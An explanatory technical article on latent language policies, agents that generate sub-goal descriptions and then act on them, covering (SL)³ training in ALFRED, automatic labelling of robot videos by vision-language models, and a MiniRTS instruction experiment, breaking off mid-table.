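# Planning with latent language: can an agent reason over the sub-goals it describes to itself?

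## What is a latent language policy, and what would count as planning with it?

A latent language policy is an artificial agent that works towards a goal in two stages. It generates short descriptions of sub-goals, in ordinary language or something close to it, and then chooses actions to carry out each sub-goal. A household robot with the goal "slice a tomato" might generate "find the knife", "pick up the knife", "find the tomato" and "slice the tomato", and act on them in that order. Researchers built the first such agents from 2017 onwards, for small games and simulated homes. Several recent robot models have the same two-stage structure.

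Papers on these agents usually call the list of descriptions a plan, but the word can mean different things. An agent trained on thousands of kitchen tasks may put "find the knife" before "slice the tomato" only because the phrases usually come in that order. Another may do so because it has predicted that slicing without a knife will fail. Both agents print the same words, and their behavior differs only when something is unusual, such as a kitchen with no knife.

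### The controller and the executor

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. The simplest design for the tomato task is a single network that maps the goal and camera images directly to movements. In *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021) divided the work between two networks. The controller, which other papers call the instructor, planner or high-level policy, generates the sub-goal descriptions. The executor, or low-level policy, turns each description into low-level actions. They tested their agent in ALFRED, a set of simulated homes with 120 rooms. The agent received images from a forward-facing camera and had 12 basic actions for moving around and handling objects.

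Write $g$ for the goal, $\tau_i$ for the $i$-th description, $o$ for observations and $a$ for actions. The controller is a probability distribution over the next description, given the goal and the descriptions so far. The executor is a probability distribution over the next action, given the current description, the observations and the actions already taken for that description. One of the executor's possible outputs is a special STOP signal, which hands control back to the controller. If $s_i$ is the stretch of actions that belongs to description $i$, the agent's contribution to the probability of a whole run is

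$$\prod_{i} \pi^{C}(\tau_i \mid \tau_{<i},\, g)\;\Big[\prod_{t \in s_i} \pi^{E}(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, o_{\le t},\, \tau_i)\Big]\;\pi^{E}(\text{STOP} \mid a_{s_i},\, o_{s_i},\, \tau_i)$$

Given the goal "slice a tomato", the controller generates "find the knife". The executor turns and steps forward until a knife is in view, then emits STOP. The controller then takes the goal plus "find the knife" as input and generates "pick up the knife".

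The executor's terms in the formula do not include the goal, so everything the executor receives about the task comes through the description. (Earlier systems often gave the executor the goal and past descriptions as well, but Sharma and colleagues found that their tasks did not need them.) The controller's term omits the observations, so this controller is equally likely to generate any given list whether the knife is on the counter or there is no knife in the house. The executor has learned to take the STOP action at the end of a sub-goal, but nothing in the formula checks that the knife is actually in the agent's hand.

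Current robot models relax some of this. A vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction to robot or vehicle actions. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes such a model as a vision-language model and a mechanism that converts its output into executable actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a hierarchical version, in which the high-level policy receives the instruction and all the images so far. It may pass down a description in words, a drawn path, a picture of the desired result or a motion command. *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) is a recent example that uses words. Its high-level policy keeps a memory of what the robot has executed and generates a subtask at every inference step, and the low-level policy switches over when the subtask changes. This kind of controller can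 at least respond when an object it needs, such as a knife, is missing.

The sub-goal descriptions are called "latent" because most of the training data does not include them. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses between input and output but that the data does not record. An unannotated demonstration in ALFRED consists of a goal and a sequence of images and actions, with no text describing the sub-goals along the way. Sharma and colleagues trained their main model on 2,000 demonstrations with written instructions and 19,000 without, and used a learning algorithm to fill in the missing descriptions. When the agent runs, its descriptions can be read, whereas "latent planning" in Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) means planning that a language model does internally without writing anything down.

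### Where the idea came from

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, started from a different problem: how to learn a new task from only a few examples. Their method begins by training an interpreter, a network $f(x;\eta,w)$ that takes an input $x$ and a description $w$ and produces an output, with $\eta$ as its weights. For this stage they had tasks with descriptions attached. For a new task with no description, they froze the weights and searched for the string that makes the interpreter fit the examples best:

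$$\arg\min_{w \in \Sigma^*} \sum_j L\big(f(x_j;\eta,w),\, y_j\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of error on example $j$, and $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all strings. This set is too large to search in full, and gradient descent does not work on discrete text, so they also trained a proposal model to guess descriptions from examples. They drew a fixed number of guesses and kept the one with the lowest loss.

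In one experiment, the task was to infer a rule from five edited words and apply it to a sixth. The method got 76% of the test cases right, against 62% for the best method that did not use descriptions in this way. On the validation set, descriptions helped only when the system could choose among them. It scored 66% with a single guess from the proposal model, the same as the baseline without language, and 80% with the best of 100 guesses.

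The experiment closest to planning was a treasure hunt on two-dimensional maps. In each task the treasure lay at a fixed offset from some landmark, say one square to the right of the triangle, and the agent had to walk there, avoiding water, and dig. It was not told the landmark or the offset. Andreas and colleagues trained the interpreter on 250 tasks with human descriptions and expert demonstrations, then tested it on 50 others that had neither. For each new task the agent drew 100 descriptions and tried each for ten episodes. It kept the description with the highest average reward, then fine-tuned the resulting behaviour. One would expect this to work because even a random description such as "go to the spade" makes the agent walk somewhere, whereas most random behaviour is useless.

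The approach worked, but the size of the effect is hard to state because the results are learning curves with no table. The maximum reward was 3, and the curves in Andreas (2018), *Learning from Language*, run over 100,000 timesteps on a scale from −1 to 3. Reward stayed low while the agent tried its descriptions, then jumped once it had picked one, immediately exceeding that of a baseline that used learned task vectors instead of text. Reward was still short of the maximum, which the researchers attributed to the interpreter overfitting its training maps, and fine-tuning raised it further.

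This is only partly planning. The agent compared alternatives by their results, but each alternative was one phrase for the whole task, so there was no sequence to get right. The agent also got those results by actually digging the holes rather than predicting them. That is fine in a game where a wrong hole does no harm, but a kitchen robot would use up too many tomatoes if it tested phrases this way.

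Instead of trying things out, an agent can predict what would happen. A world model predicts the state or image that would follow from an action or a completed sub-goal, and a value model scores how good a real or predicted state is for reaching the goal. With both, an agent can reject a bad sub-goal before acting on it. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) describes a system in which the agent predicts the outcomes of candidate actions in this way.

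### Three abilities that share a name

This literature uses "planning" for at least three abilities: producing a plausible sequence, comparing alternative sequences by their predicted consequences, and detecting and repairing a faulty plan. An agent can have one without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Generating a plausible sequence of sub-goals is the least demanding form of planning. Sharma and colleagues built their controller on a small pretrained language model, and suggest that such models already encode facts like the need to find a knife before slicing a tomato. They gave the controller goals unlike those in its training data. For "clean and cool an apple", it generated a sensible plan to go to the sink and then the fridge. For "clean the bowl then slice it", it had the agent wash the bowl, fetch a knife and slice the bowl. Both plans are equally fluent and have the same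 form, but the controller had no step for rejecting a plan because of its consequences, such as those of slicing a bowl.

An agent would show this ability if, for goals outside its training data, a high proportion of its sequences could be executed in order and achieved the goal. In formal planning problems, a program can check this. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a typical checker, which parses each action, tests whether its preconditions hold in the current state, and confirms at the end that the goal holds. Language models can now produce valid plans by themselves, although Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that they could neither plan nor verify plans without help. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 newly generated problems and checked every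 plan by program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the strongest specialised planner and none for GPT-3.5.

They also replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which should severely impair a system that only recites familiar phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. In some domains its reasoning showed that it had recognised the puzzle behind the random names, but in the four domains where it never did, it lost only seven tasks in total, so it was doing more than reciting. It has a large advantage over a kitchen robot, though, because the problem statement lists every action's preconditions and effects.

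An agent can produce a valid plan without comparing alternatives, so showing that it compares them takes separate evidence. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They tested an agent with no explicit world model that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal activity and used them to read off where it was going to push each box. In some levels, they saw it form a short route, drop it as infeasible and build a longer one. When they altered these internal representations, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

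The intervention matters because neither predicting what a system will do next nor seeing it succeed at a task shows that it planned. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model which always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable and plans nothing. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a rhyme word before it starts the second line. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B also finds a rhyme, "habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it had chosen the word in advance, because the relevant internal features only had an effect at the last word.

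Suppose the tomato agent considers both "get the knife from the drawer" and "get the knife from the dishwasher", and has a prediction for each. An experimenter could test whether it uses these predictions by changing one, so that it now predicts the drawer is locked, while keeping the goal and the current image the same. If the agent switches to the dishwasher, the prediction affected its choice. An agent that goes to the drawer regardless isn't using the comparison to choose.

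Detecting and repairing a faulty plan is another separate ability, since an agent might choose well among candidate plans and still carry on when the chosen one breaks. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) has separate tests for generating a plan, for judging whether a given plan will execute (and explaining why if it will not), and for replanning after an unexpected change. A fair test for the tomato agent would include intact plans as well as plans with "pick up the knife" deleted. The agent should flag only the broken plans, and its repaired versions should pass the same check as any other plan.

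Behaviour that looks like repair may not be repair. Suppose the knife slips from the gripper, and a controller that receives camera images generates "pick up the knife" again. This is useful, but the controller may only be producing the phrase that usually goes with an image of a knife on the floor and an empty hand. Finding a fault in a step the agent has not yet reached is better evidence of repair, because there is no image of the failure to respond to.

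### Why it matters that nobody wrote the descriptions

If a person has annotated a demonstration, the agent's text can be compared with the annotation. Without one, there is no record of what a description should mean or whether it is the right one.

A description's grounding is its link to the objects, states and actions it stands for. Success at a task is poor evidence of grounding. In the image experiments of Andreas and colleagues, the system saw four pictures that illustrated a concept and had to decide whether a fifth fitted it. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, yet its descriptions rarely matched the true ones. In one case, the concept was "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse" and the system inferred "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle", but it still answered correctly about the fifth picture.

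Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, note that the messages between controller and executor could be arbitrary strings without some source of information about what people take them to mean. Usually that source is an executor pretrained on human demonstrations, but further training can undo the effect of this pretraining. If reward depends only on what the agent does, an agent that says "fetch the spoon" and fetches the knife scores as well as one that says "fetch the knife" and fetches it. Semantic drift happens when training moves what a description makes the agent do away from the ordinary meaning of the words.

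A description can be grounded and still be the wrong step. "Pick up the knife" is wrong, for example, if the agent is already holding the tomato. Formal puzzles have a written list of preconditions to rule out such steps. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem about stacking blocks, the agent can put down a block only if it is holding it. Nobody has written such a list for "place the apple in the sink, clean it with water, take apple out", a step from the controller of Sharma and colleagues.

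Similar doubts apply to chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer. The usual worry there is about faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects the process that produces the answer. A latent language policy has the same problem with its actions. The controller can state a sensible sub-goal while the executor responds mostly to the camera image and does whatever usually happens in that kitchen.

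## How can an agent learn sub-goal descriptions that nobody wrote for it?

The direct way to train a controller is to have people watch every demonstration and write down its steps. Earlier latent language policies depended on such data, which Sharma and colleagues note had confined them to short tasks, restricted language or synthetic text. Their method, semi-supervised skill learning with latent language, or (SL)³, uses written steps for about a tenth of the training data and infers the steps for the rest.

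In the annotated tenth of the demonstrations, someone has listed the sub-goals, such as "find the knife" and "pick up the knife", but has not marked which actions belong to which phrase. No demonstration contains the STOP signal that the executor has to learn. The algorithm therefore has to find the boundaries between steps in every demonstration, and it also has to find the descriptions in the nine-tenths that have no annotations.

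### One likelihood for words, boundaries and actions

Sharma and colleagues give every action an alignment variable, where $\alpha_t = j$ means that the agent took action $t$ while carrying out description $j$. Since the agent carries out its descriptions in order, $\alpha$ either stays the same from one action to the next or goes up by one. The actions aligned to one description form a segment. The joint probability $p(d, g, \tau, \alpha)$ of a demonstration $d$ with its goal, descriptions and alignment is proportional to the same product as for a run of the agent, which multiplies the controller's probability for each description by the executor's probabilities for the actions in its segment and for the STOP that ends it. The constant of proportionality covers how the simulated house responds to actions, which neither network affects. In training, the actions are given, and the algorithm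 infers the descriptions and segment boundaries that best explain them.

Training looks for the largest total log-probability over both kinds of data:

$$\max_{\hat\tau,\,\hat\alpha,\,\theta}\;\sum_{(d,g)\in D}\log p(d, g, \hat\tau, \hat\alpha)\;+\sum_{(d,g,\tau)\in D^{\text{ann}}}\log p(d, g, \tau, \hat\alpha)$$

$D$ is the set of unannotated demonstrations, $D^{\text{ann}}$ is the annotated set, and $\theta$ stands for the weights of both networks. A hat marks something the algorithm has to guess. The descriptions have a hat only in the sum over $D$, because a person supplied the ones in the annotated set.

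A description can be any string, so searching for the segments, their descriptions and the network parameters all at once is infeasible. (SL)³ updates one of these at a time and keeps the others fixed. It segments the demonstrations, labels the segments, refits the networks to the result, and repeats.

### Segmenting a demonstration by hand

Suppose a demonstration has four actions and two descriptions, "find the knife" and "pick up the knife". The table gives invented log-probabilities for each action under each description. To keep the arithmetic short, they do not depend on earlier actions and leave out the STOP signal.

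| Description | turn right | step forward | look down | pick up knife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "find the knife" | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −5.0 |
| "pick up the knife" | −3.0 | −2.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

A value near zero means the executor would very probably take that action. Turning right clearly goes with finding the knife. Looking down is plausible under both descriptions, so the boundary could fall before or after it.

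Let $S(i,j)$ be the best score for the first $i$ actions when action $i$ belongs to description $j$. Then

$$S(i,j)=\max_{k<i}\big[\,S(k,\,j-1)+\log \pi^{E}(a_{k+1:i}\mid o_{k+1:i},\,\tau_j)\,\big]$$

To score a stretch that ends at action $i$, the program tries every action $k$ at which the previous description could have ended, and keeps the best. For "find the knife" there is no previous description, so the scores are running totals along the top row: −0.5, −0.9, −2.1 and −7.1. For "pick up the knife" to end at the fourth action, there are three possibilities:

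- "Find the knife" ends after the turn: −0.5 + (−2.5 − 0.7 − 0.2) = −3.9.
- "Find the knife" ends after the step forward: −0.9 + (−0.7 − 0.2) = −1.8.
- "Find the knife" ends after looking down: −2.1 + (−0.2) = −2.3.

The best score is −1.8, so the program places the boundary after the step forward and treats looking down as the start of picking up the knife. The controller's terms don't affect this choice, because the two descriptions are the same for every split.

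Trying every split is practical when there are only three, but the average ALFRED demonstration has 50 actions, which can be cut into ten segments in about two billion ways. The recurrence finds the best split in about 25,000 steps, a number that grows as the number of descriptions times the square of the number of actions. It can reuse the best split of each opening stretch of actions because the executor's probabilities inside a segment do not depend on where the earlier boundaries are.

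In the first round there is no trained executor to supply the log-probabilities, and an untrained one gives very poor boundaries. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which a sequence passes through a few unobserved states. They fitted one with three states to the recorded actions, without using any language, and put a boundary wherever the state changed. The resulting segmentation was 87.9% accurate when compared with ALFRED's true segmentation.

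### Labelling the segments and refitting the networks

Once a demonstration is split into segments, each segment needs a description. There are too many possible strings to compare them all, so (SL)³ trains a third network, the inference network, to predict the description from the goal, the actions in the segment and the actions in the next segment. The next segment presumably helps because a series of turns and steps could be a search for any object, but if the agent then picks up a knife, it was probably looking for a knife.

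The inference network first learns from the annotated demonstrations, then labels the others by choosing the most probable description for each segment separately. This method does not take into account whether the controller would have generated that list of descriptions or whether the executor could follow it. The labels therefore only approximate the best ones, and a round of labelling can lower the overall likelihood instead of raising it. The human-written descriptions do not change during training.

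This labelling is made easier by ALFRED's recorded actions, which already name the objects. Sharma and colleagues turn an action such as put(cup, table) into the sentence "put the cup on the table" before the networks use it, so the inference network needs to do little more than paraphrase to label the segment. They also found that giving it the camera images did not improve its accuracy. Labelling would be much harder with recordings from a physical robot, because these usually consist of video and joint or gripper movements, with no object names in the actions.

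Refitting is ordinary supervised training with the descriptions and segment boundaries temporarily fixed. The controller learns to generate each description from the goal and the descriptions before it. The executor learns to produce each segment's actions and then STOP, and the inference network also trains on the new labels. In the worked example, the executor would now learn that picking up a knife begins with looking down. The same boundary would then score even better in the next round, which helps if the boundary was right but can entrench it if it was wrong.

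### What the method achieved in ALFRED

ALFRED contains 8,055 expert demonstrations and 25,743 sets of English instructions, about three per demonstration, which is presumably why the 2,000 annotated and 19,000 unannotated training items outnumber the demonstrations. To compare versions of the method, Sharma and colleagues counted how often the predicted actions for a sub-task exactly matched the recorded ones, ignoring whether the agent had selected the right object in the image.

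| Version | Sub-tasks matched |
|---|---|
| 10% of annotations | 56% |
| All annotations | 58% |
| True segment boundaries supplied | 65% |
| Networks fitted to annotated demonstrations only | 52% |
| No language-model pretraining, 10% of annotations | 49% |

The small gap between 56% and 58% is the main evidence that most of the annotation was unnecessary. Elsewhere in the table, training on the 19,000 demonstrations with inferred descriptions added four points over using the 2,000 annotated ones alone, and pretraining on ordinary text added seven. Providing the true boundaries added at least seven more, so knowing where steps begin and end helped the agent more than another 19,000 sets of human instructions did.

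These figures come from comparing predicted actions with a recording. When the agent acted in the simulated homes, the version trained on all the annotations completed 53% of sub-tasks. A network that mapped goals directly to actions completed 25%, and one that generated descriptions but didn't divide the demonstrations into segments completed 39%. The fully annotated version's success varied widely around its 53% average. It completed 82% of cooling sub-tasks and 75% of heating sub-tasks, but only 15% of those that required it to walk to something.

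Nearly every household task involves several walks. If each walk succeeded independently 15% of the time, all three walks in a three-walk task would succeed about 0.3% of the time. The end-to-end results are consistent with that. (SL)³ completed 0.0% of whole tasks on its own, 16.1% with a navigation module from another system, HLSM, and 40.4% with a route planner that had ground-truth information about the environment.

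HLSM alone completed 17.2% of tasks, so the hybrid did not beat it. But HLSM's training relied on handmade, ALFRED-specific rules for converting actions into plans, whereas (SL)³ inferred its descriptions from a small set of examples. The 40.4% result is better evidence about the descriptions because that test removed most of the navigation problem, though the agent still failed to complete about three tasks in five.

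Another experiment casts some doubt on how much the descriptions contributed. Sharma and colleagues replaced every walk in the data with a single teleport action, which cut the average demonstration from 50 actions to 9. (SL)³ then scored 55.6%, the version without segmentation 56.7%, and the direct network with no descriptions 53.6%. Dividing the task into described steps therefore made little difference on short sequences. The advantage came from long demonstrations, in which navigation makes up about four-fifths of the actions and can outweigh the rest unless the agent learns it separately.

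### Plans for unfamiliar goals

Because the controller is a language model, it accepts any goal that someone can type. Sharma and colleagues tested it on goals with objects, verbs and combinations of tasks that were missing from the training data. They report selected plans rather than a success rate, and say that the agent would need further work to turn such plans into actions.

Many of the plans are sensible. Asked to scrub an apple, the controller had the agent take it to the sink and scrub it with water. Asked to put two iPhones on the table, it repeated the steps for fetching and placing the first phone with the second. Other plans contain errors that suggest where the sensible ones come from. For "clean and cool a carrot", the first step was to find the lettuce and the next was to pick up the carrot. For "roll an apple", the agent was to go to "the roll" and roll the apple on it. A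 request to slice, clean, heat and again clean a tomato produced a plan with only one cleaning step, at the end.

The most revealing failure is a plan to clean a bowl and then slice it. The last step after the slicing is to put the knife down in the bowl, as though the bowl were still intact. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete model of what objects allow an agent to do, and note that the controller cannot detect an impossible goal.

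This is hard to avoid when a controller receives only the goal and its own earlier descriptions, because the probability it gives a phrase reflects how well the phrase continues the text. A wider search over its outputs would find more probable lists, but would still not compare how each list would affect the bowl.

The training data doesn't teach the controller to recognize sub-goals that can't be carried out. Every demonstration is an expert completing a task, so the objective rewards the controller for reproducing what experts did, and the controller never trains on a plan that failed. An impossible sub-goal like "slice the bowl" differs from hundreds of good plans by only one noun.

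### What an "unannotated" demonstration still presupposes

Even the unannotated demonstrations in this experiment include a goal in English, expert actions and object names inside those actions. The 2,000 annotated items also include descriptions that human annotators did not write. ALFRED's original navigation instructions are detailed directions ("turn to the left and go to the end of the counter"), which are useless for planning in an unfamiliar house. Sharma and colleagues replaced them with short templates such as "find the knife", taking the object's name from the formal plans that ALFRED stores with its demonstrations. About four-fifths of the actions are navigation, so these templates describe most of the recorded actions.

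How much of this could an agent do without? Suppose there were no seed labels (the human-written examples that start the process off) and no pretrained language model. The algorithm could still look for descriptions that make the actions predictable. But take any controller and executor that it might end up with, and any rule $\sigma$ that exchanges strings one for one, turning "pick up the knife" into "zub 14" and so on. Now build a second agent. Its controller generates $\sigma(\tau)$ wherever the original generated $\tau$, and its executor responds to $\sigma(\tau)$ exactly as the original responded to $\tau$. For every demonstration,

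$$p'(d, g, \sigma(\tau), \alpha) = p(d, g, \tau, \alpha)$$

The two agents behave identically and fit the data equally well, so the objective doesn't favour the one that uses English. Some codes may be easier for a particular network to learn, but there is no reason for those to be English. This is the most extreme form of the general worry that Jacob, Lewis and Andreas raised about arbitrary messages.

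The three states of the hidden Markov model from the first round divided demonstrations in mostly the right places, and they have no names. An agent could plan over such states if it learned what followed from each one, but a person could not read the plan, and the agent could not draw on text about knives and tomatoes.

Seed labels directly favor English descriptions over arbitrary codes. If the agent replaced "pick up the knife" with "zub 14", it would fit the 2,000 annotated demonstrations much worse. A pretrained language model partly serves the same purpose, because it gives "find the knife, pick up the knife" a far higher probability than a string of invented syllables. But it can't ensure that words refer to the right things, since the agent's plans would be just as fluent if it used "fork" for spoons and "spoon" for forks. In (SL)³, the connection between the text and the world comes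 mostly from the seed labels, with help from the object names in the actions. Sharma and colleagues found that 5 to 10% of the annotations were enough for good performance, though that still means people described a thousand or more items.

### Vision-language models as annotators

More recent projects use a vision-language model to connect words to things. The model has already learned from images and text what picking up a knife looks like, so it can label a robot video without any seed labels from that robot. The researchers then train their policy on the finished labels. The descriptions are no longer latent when the policy is trained, so these projects don't need the alternation in (SL)³, and the executor no longer influences where the boundaries fall.

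In *Do What You Say* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues gave Google's Gemini each demonstration video and its overall instruction, and in a single pass it returned a one-sentence description and an end time for every sub-task. They then checked all the labels by hand. People were still writing such labels for other datasets that year. In *METIS* (2025), for example, annotators divided each video into intervals and recorded the action, the hand and the object for each.

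By 2026 the datasets were too large for that kind of checking. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3.6-27B labelled an entire pretraining dataset fully automatically. *PDRVLA* (2026) covers about 1.88 million episodes and 20,101 hours. It reuses labels that came with the source data and has Qwen3.8-27B write the rest from sparsely sampled frames.

Few of these projects measure how often the labels are right, and those that do measure different things. The highest figure comes from *Physical Words* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used a GPT model to divide about 7,000 hours of human and robot demonstrations into stages and label each stage with one of 16 action words. The model's labels agreed with human ones on 95% of 500 random samples. Most of the errors involved ambiguous or incidental movements. For example, the model might label a finger tapping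 the table during a pause as a click.

Choosing "pick" or "push" from a list of 16 is a modest test, since the label names neither the object nor the place. In *RoboAtom*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter one, counting an episode as correct only if every step had the right meaning and boundaries that matched the physical events. GPT-5.6-sol, the best general model they tested, got 46% of episodes right. Its accuracy on individual steps could be much higher. If an episode has five steps and a model gets each one right 86% of the time, independently, it will get about 47% of episodes right. But a controller trained on those labels would still be learning from an imperfect list of steps in about half the episodes.

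The errors are mostly in timing. On Wei and colleagues' benchmark of 500 human-labelled videos, GPT-5.6-sol scored 63.4 out of 100 for putting the right skills in the right order, regardless of timing. It scored only 28.0 when a segment had to overlap the true one by at least 70% to count, even though the labels did not have to match. The general models they analysed also produced about one and a half times the true number of segments on short videos and little more than half the true number on long ones. Timing was also the part of the problem that hurt (SL)³'s performance most.

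One response is to take the boundaries from the robot's movements instead. In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, Lu and Pan (2026) used changes in arm, base and gripper motion to divide 87 recordings of a two-armed mobile robot, then asked GPT-5.5 only what was happening in each part. Nine reviewers accepted 90.5% of the time divisions but 78.7% of the descriptions of what an arm was doing. The gap was wider for folding clothes, where they accepted 96.2% of the divisions and 66.0% of the descriptions.

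These acceptance rates are probably generous, because a reviewer who has just read a plausible description may not think of a better one. The three reviewers with annotation experience were stricter than the six without. All three reviewers of a clip accepted the arm labels in only 56.7% of cases. Lu and Pan also ran the model three times on identical input from five tasks. It identified the same object in each hand every time, but gave the same verb for the left arm only 63% of the time. This matters for a latent language policy because the executor may receive "adjust", "press" and "touch" for the same movement.

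Other evidence suggests that the robot's own measurements help with meaning as well as timing. Kang, Tamarkin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Grounded Task-Context-Aware Imitation Learning for Robotic Disassembly*, tested five models against human labels on 694 samples from ten recordings of a robot unplugging connectors. GPT-5 was the most accurate. The models did substantially better when the prompt also described the forces, the gripper's width and the arm's position in words. These measurements make it obvious when the gripper has closed on nothing, which is easy to miss in a photograph.

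A labelling model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. *RoboChrono* (2026) tested five open-weight models on questions about robot videos, with and without the images. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 22.1 percentage points at recognising the current action, but by only 0.7 at predicting the next one. The models could guess the next step about as well from the task and the usual order of events alone. Labelling is closer to recognition, so it depends more on the images, but a model could still label a blurred stretch of video with the step that normally comes there. That label would be wrong when the demonstration departs from the usual order, and those demonstrations are the ones from which a controller could learn something besides that order.

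### Whether people have dropped out of the process

Wei and colleagues put the cost of careful human annotation at about $100 per hour of video, compared with $4.33 for GPT-5.6-sol on their benchmark. They still had people correct a set of seed annotations, and a program called PhysExtend copied each one to other recordings of the same task.

PhysExtend closely resembles the segmentation step of (SL)³. It starts from an ordered list of skills and uses dynamic programming to find the best set of boundaries for a new recording. It penalises boundaries that do not fit the reference recording, give a skill an odd duration or miss the opening and closing of the gripper, whereas (SL)³ uses an executor's log-probabilities. With one human-labelled example per task, PhysExtend got 69% of episodes fully right, compared with 46% for GPT-5.6-sol. The test included only tasks in which every recording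 followed the same sequence of skills, which made the job easier. Wei and colleagues excluded tasks from copying if some recordings had an extra step, such as emptying the dustpan after sweeping.

The method helped them label 1.45 million recordings, far more than people had watched, and they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on part of the labelled data. On their benchmark, the model scored 30.1 for getting both the skill and its timing right, compared with 21.4 for GPT-5.6-sol, and it cost less than a cent per hour of video. Earlier in development, the same base model scored 6.6 when trained on noisy labels from existing public datasets, and 17.1 after they standardised the vocabulary and removed ambiguous cases.

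Even when labelling is fully automatic, people decide what counts as a step. *From Foundation to Application* gives its model a closed list of 18 actions and a rule that grasping, carrying and releasing an object count as one sub-task. Wei and colleagues treat picking and placing as two. In Macrodata's *WGO Bench*, an outside test of automatic sub-task labels, a new segment starts when the state visibly changes, not at every small adjustment. For its real-robot tasks, *ActMem* (2026) has Qwen3-VL choose from a fixed list of phrases and discards any other output. People then spot-check the labels. These restrictions make labels consistent, but an action that isn't listed will get the wrong phrase or none.

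Checking is partly automatic too. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to propose the sub-tasks, refine their boundaries and then verify the sequence for coherence and order. A sequence that fails gets one automatic revision, and people review whatever remains unresolved. Because the same model proposes and verifies the sub-tasks, it may accept a misreading that it made earlier.

So people now annotate far fewer robot demonstrations, but they still provide most of what the seed labels supplied in (SL)³. They do this through the captions and other text used to train vision-language models, lists of permitted actions, and small sets of corrected examples. An agent that learns from these labels has descriptions that nobody wrote for its particular demonstrations, but the words in them were linked to objects and actions by descriptions that people wrote for other purposes.

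Better models will not remove all of the disagreement, because some of it is about what counts as one step. When Wei and colleagues inspected their copied labels, they found that 80.5% of episodes were labeled correctly in tasks where the human seed annotations agreed with one another, and 57.4% in tasks where they did not. In some of the tasks with disagreement, the robot had done different things, while in others annotators had divided the same sequence of movements differently.

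## Does writing sub-goals down help the agent act, or is it enough to train on them?

Agents that use sub-goal descriptions often do better than agents that don't. In ALFRED, Sharma and colleagues' agent completed about twice as many sub-tasks as a network that mapped goals directly to actions. But their agent had learned from written steps that the network never saw, and it also generated its own steps as it worked, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one helped. If the benefit comes from the training, a robot could learn from the phrase "pick up the knife" without ever needing to generate it. It would react faster, since generating text takes time, but it would have no written plan for anyone to check and no written alternatives to compare.

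### Four explanations for the same gain

Words may help because different tasks reuse them, so an agent that can follow "pick up the knife" and "find the fork" already has most of what it needs for "pick up the fork". Or the labels may act as extra supervision. To predict "pick up the knife", a network must represent that the knife matters, and it can use this to choose actions even if it never outputs the phrase. The text may also serve as memory, since the agent can reread a note that it has washed the apple even if the apple looks the same as before. Or generating text may simply add computation at run time, because the network does another round of processing for each extra word before it acts.

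More than one of these can be true, and a different experiment separates each pair.

| Explanations to separate | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Shared structure and extra supervision | Train on the same labels, either as words or as one arbitrary symbol per label. Shared structure predicts that words do better. |
| Shared structure and memory | Keep the record of past steps but store it as arbitrary symbols. Memory predicts no loss. |
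| Shared structure and computation | Replace the text with the same number of meaningless tokens. Computation predicts no loss. |
| Extra supervision and memory | Train on the labels, then delete past descriptions at run time. Memory predicts a loss. |
| Extra supervision and computation | Train on the labels, then generate no text at run time. Computation predicts a loss. |
| Memory and computation | Generate each description, act on it, then delete it. Memory predicts a loss. |

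### Words and symbols in a strategy game

The clearest evidence for shared structure comes from *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019). Hu, Gong and colleagues built a version of MiniRTS, a real-time strategy game in which each side gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains an army. Its unit types beat one another roughly as in rock-paper-scissors: spearmen are effective against cavalry, cavalry against swordsmen, and swordsmen against spearmen.

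The data came from people playing in pairs against computer opponents. One person wrote instructions but could not control the game, and the other carried them out. This produced 5,392 games and 76,045 instructions, about 14 per game, each followed by roughly seven low-level actions. More than 50,000 of the instructions were distinct. A typical complex instruction was to send a catapult, protected by a dragon, to attack the northern guard tower.

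Hu and colleagues then trained a controller to imitate the instruction writers and several executors to imitate the players. The executors differed only in how they encoded an instruction. Each resulting agent played against one that imitated the human actions without using language.

| Executor | Won | Lost | Drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| One symbol per instruction | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
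| Words, ignoring their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

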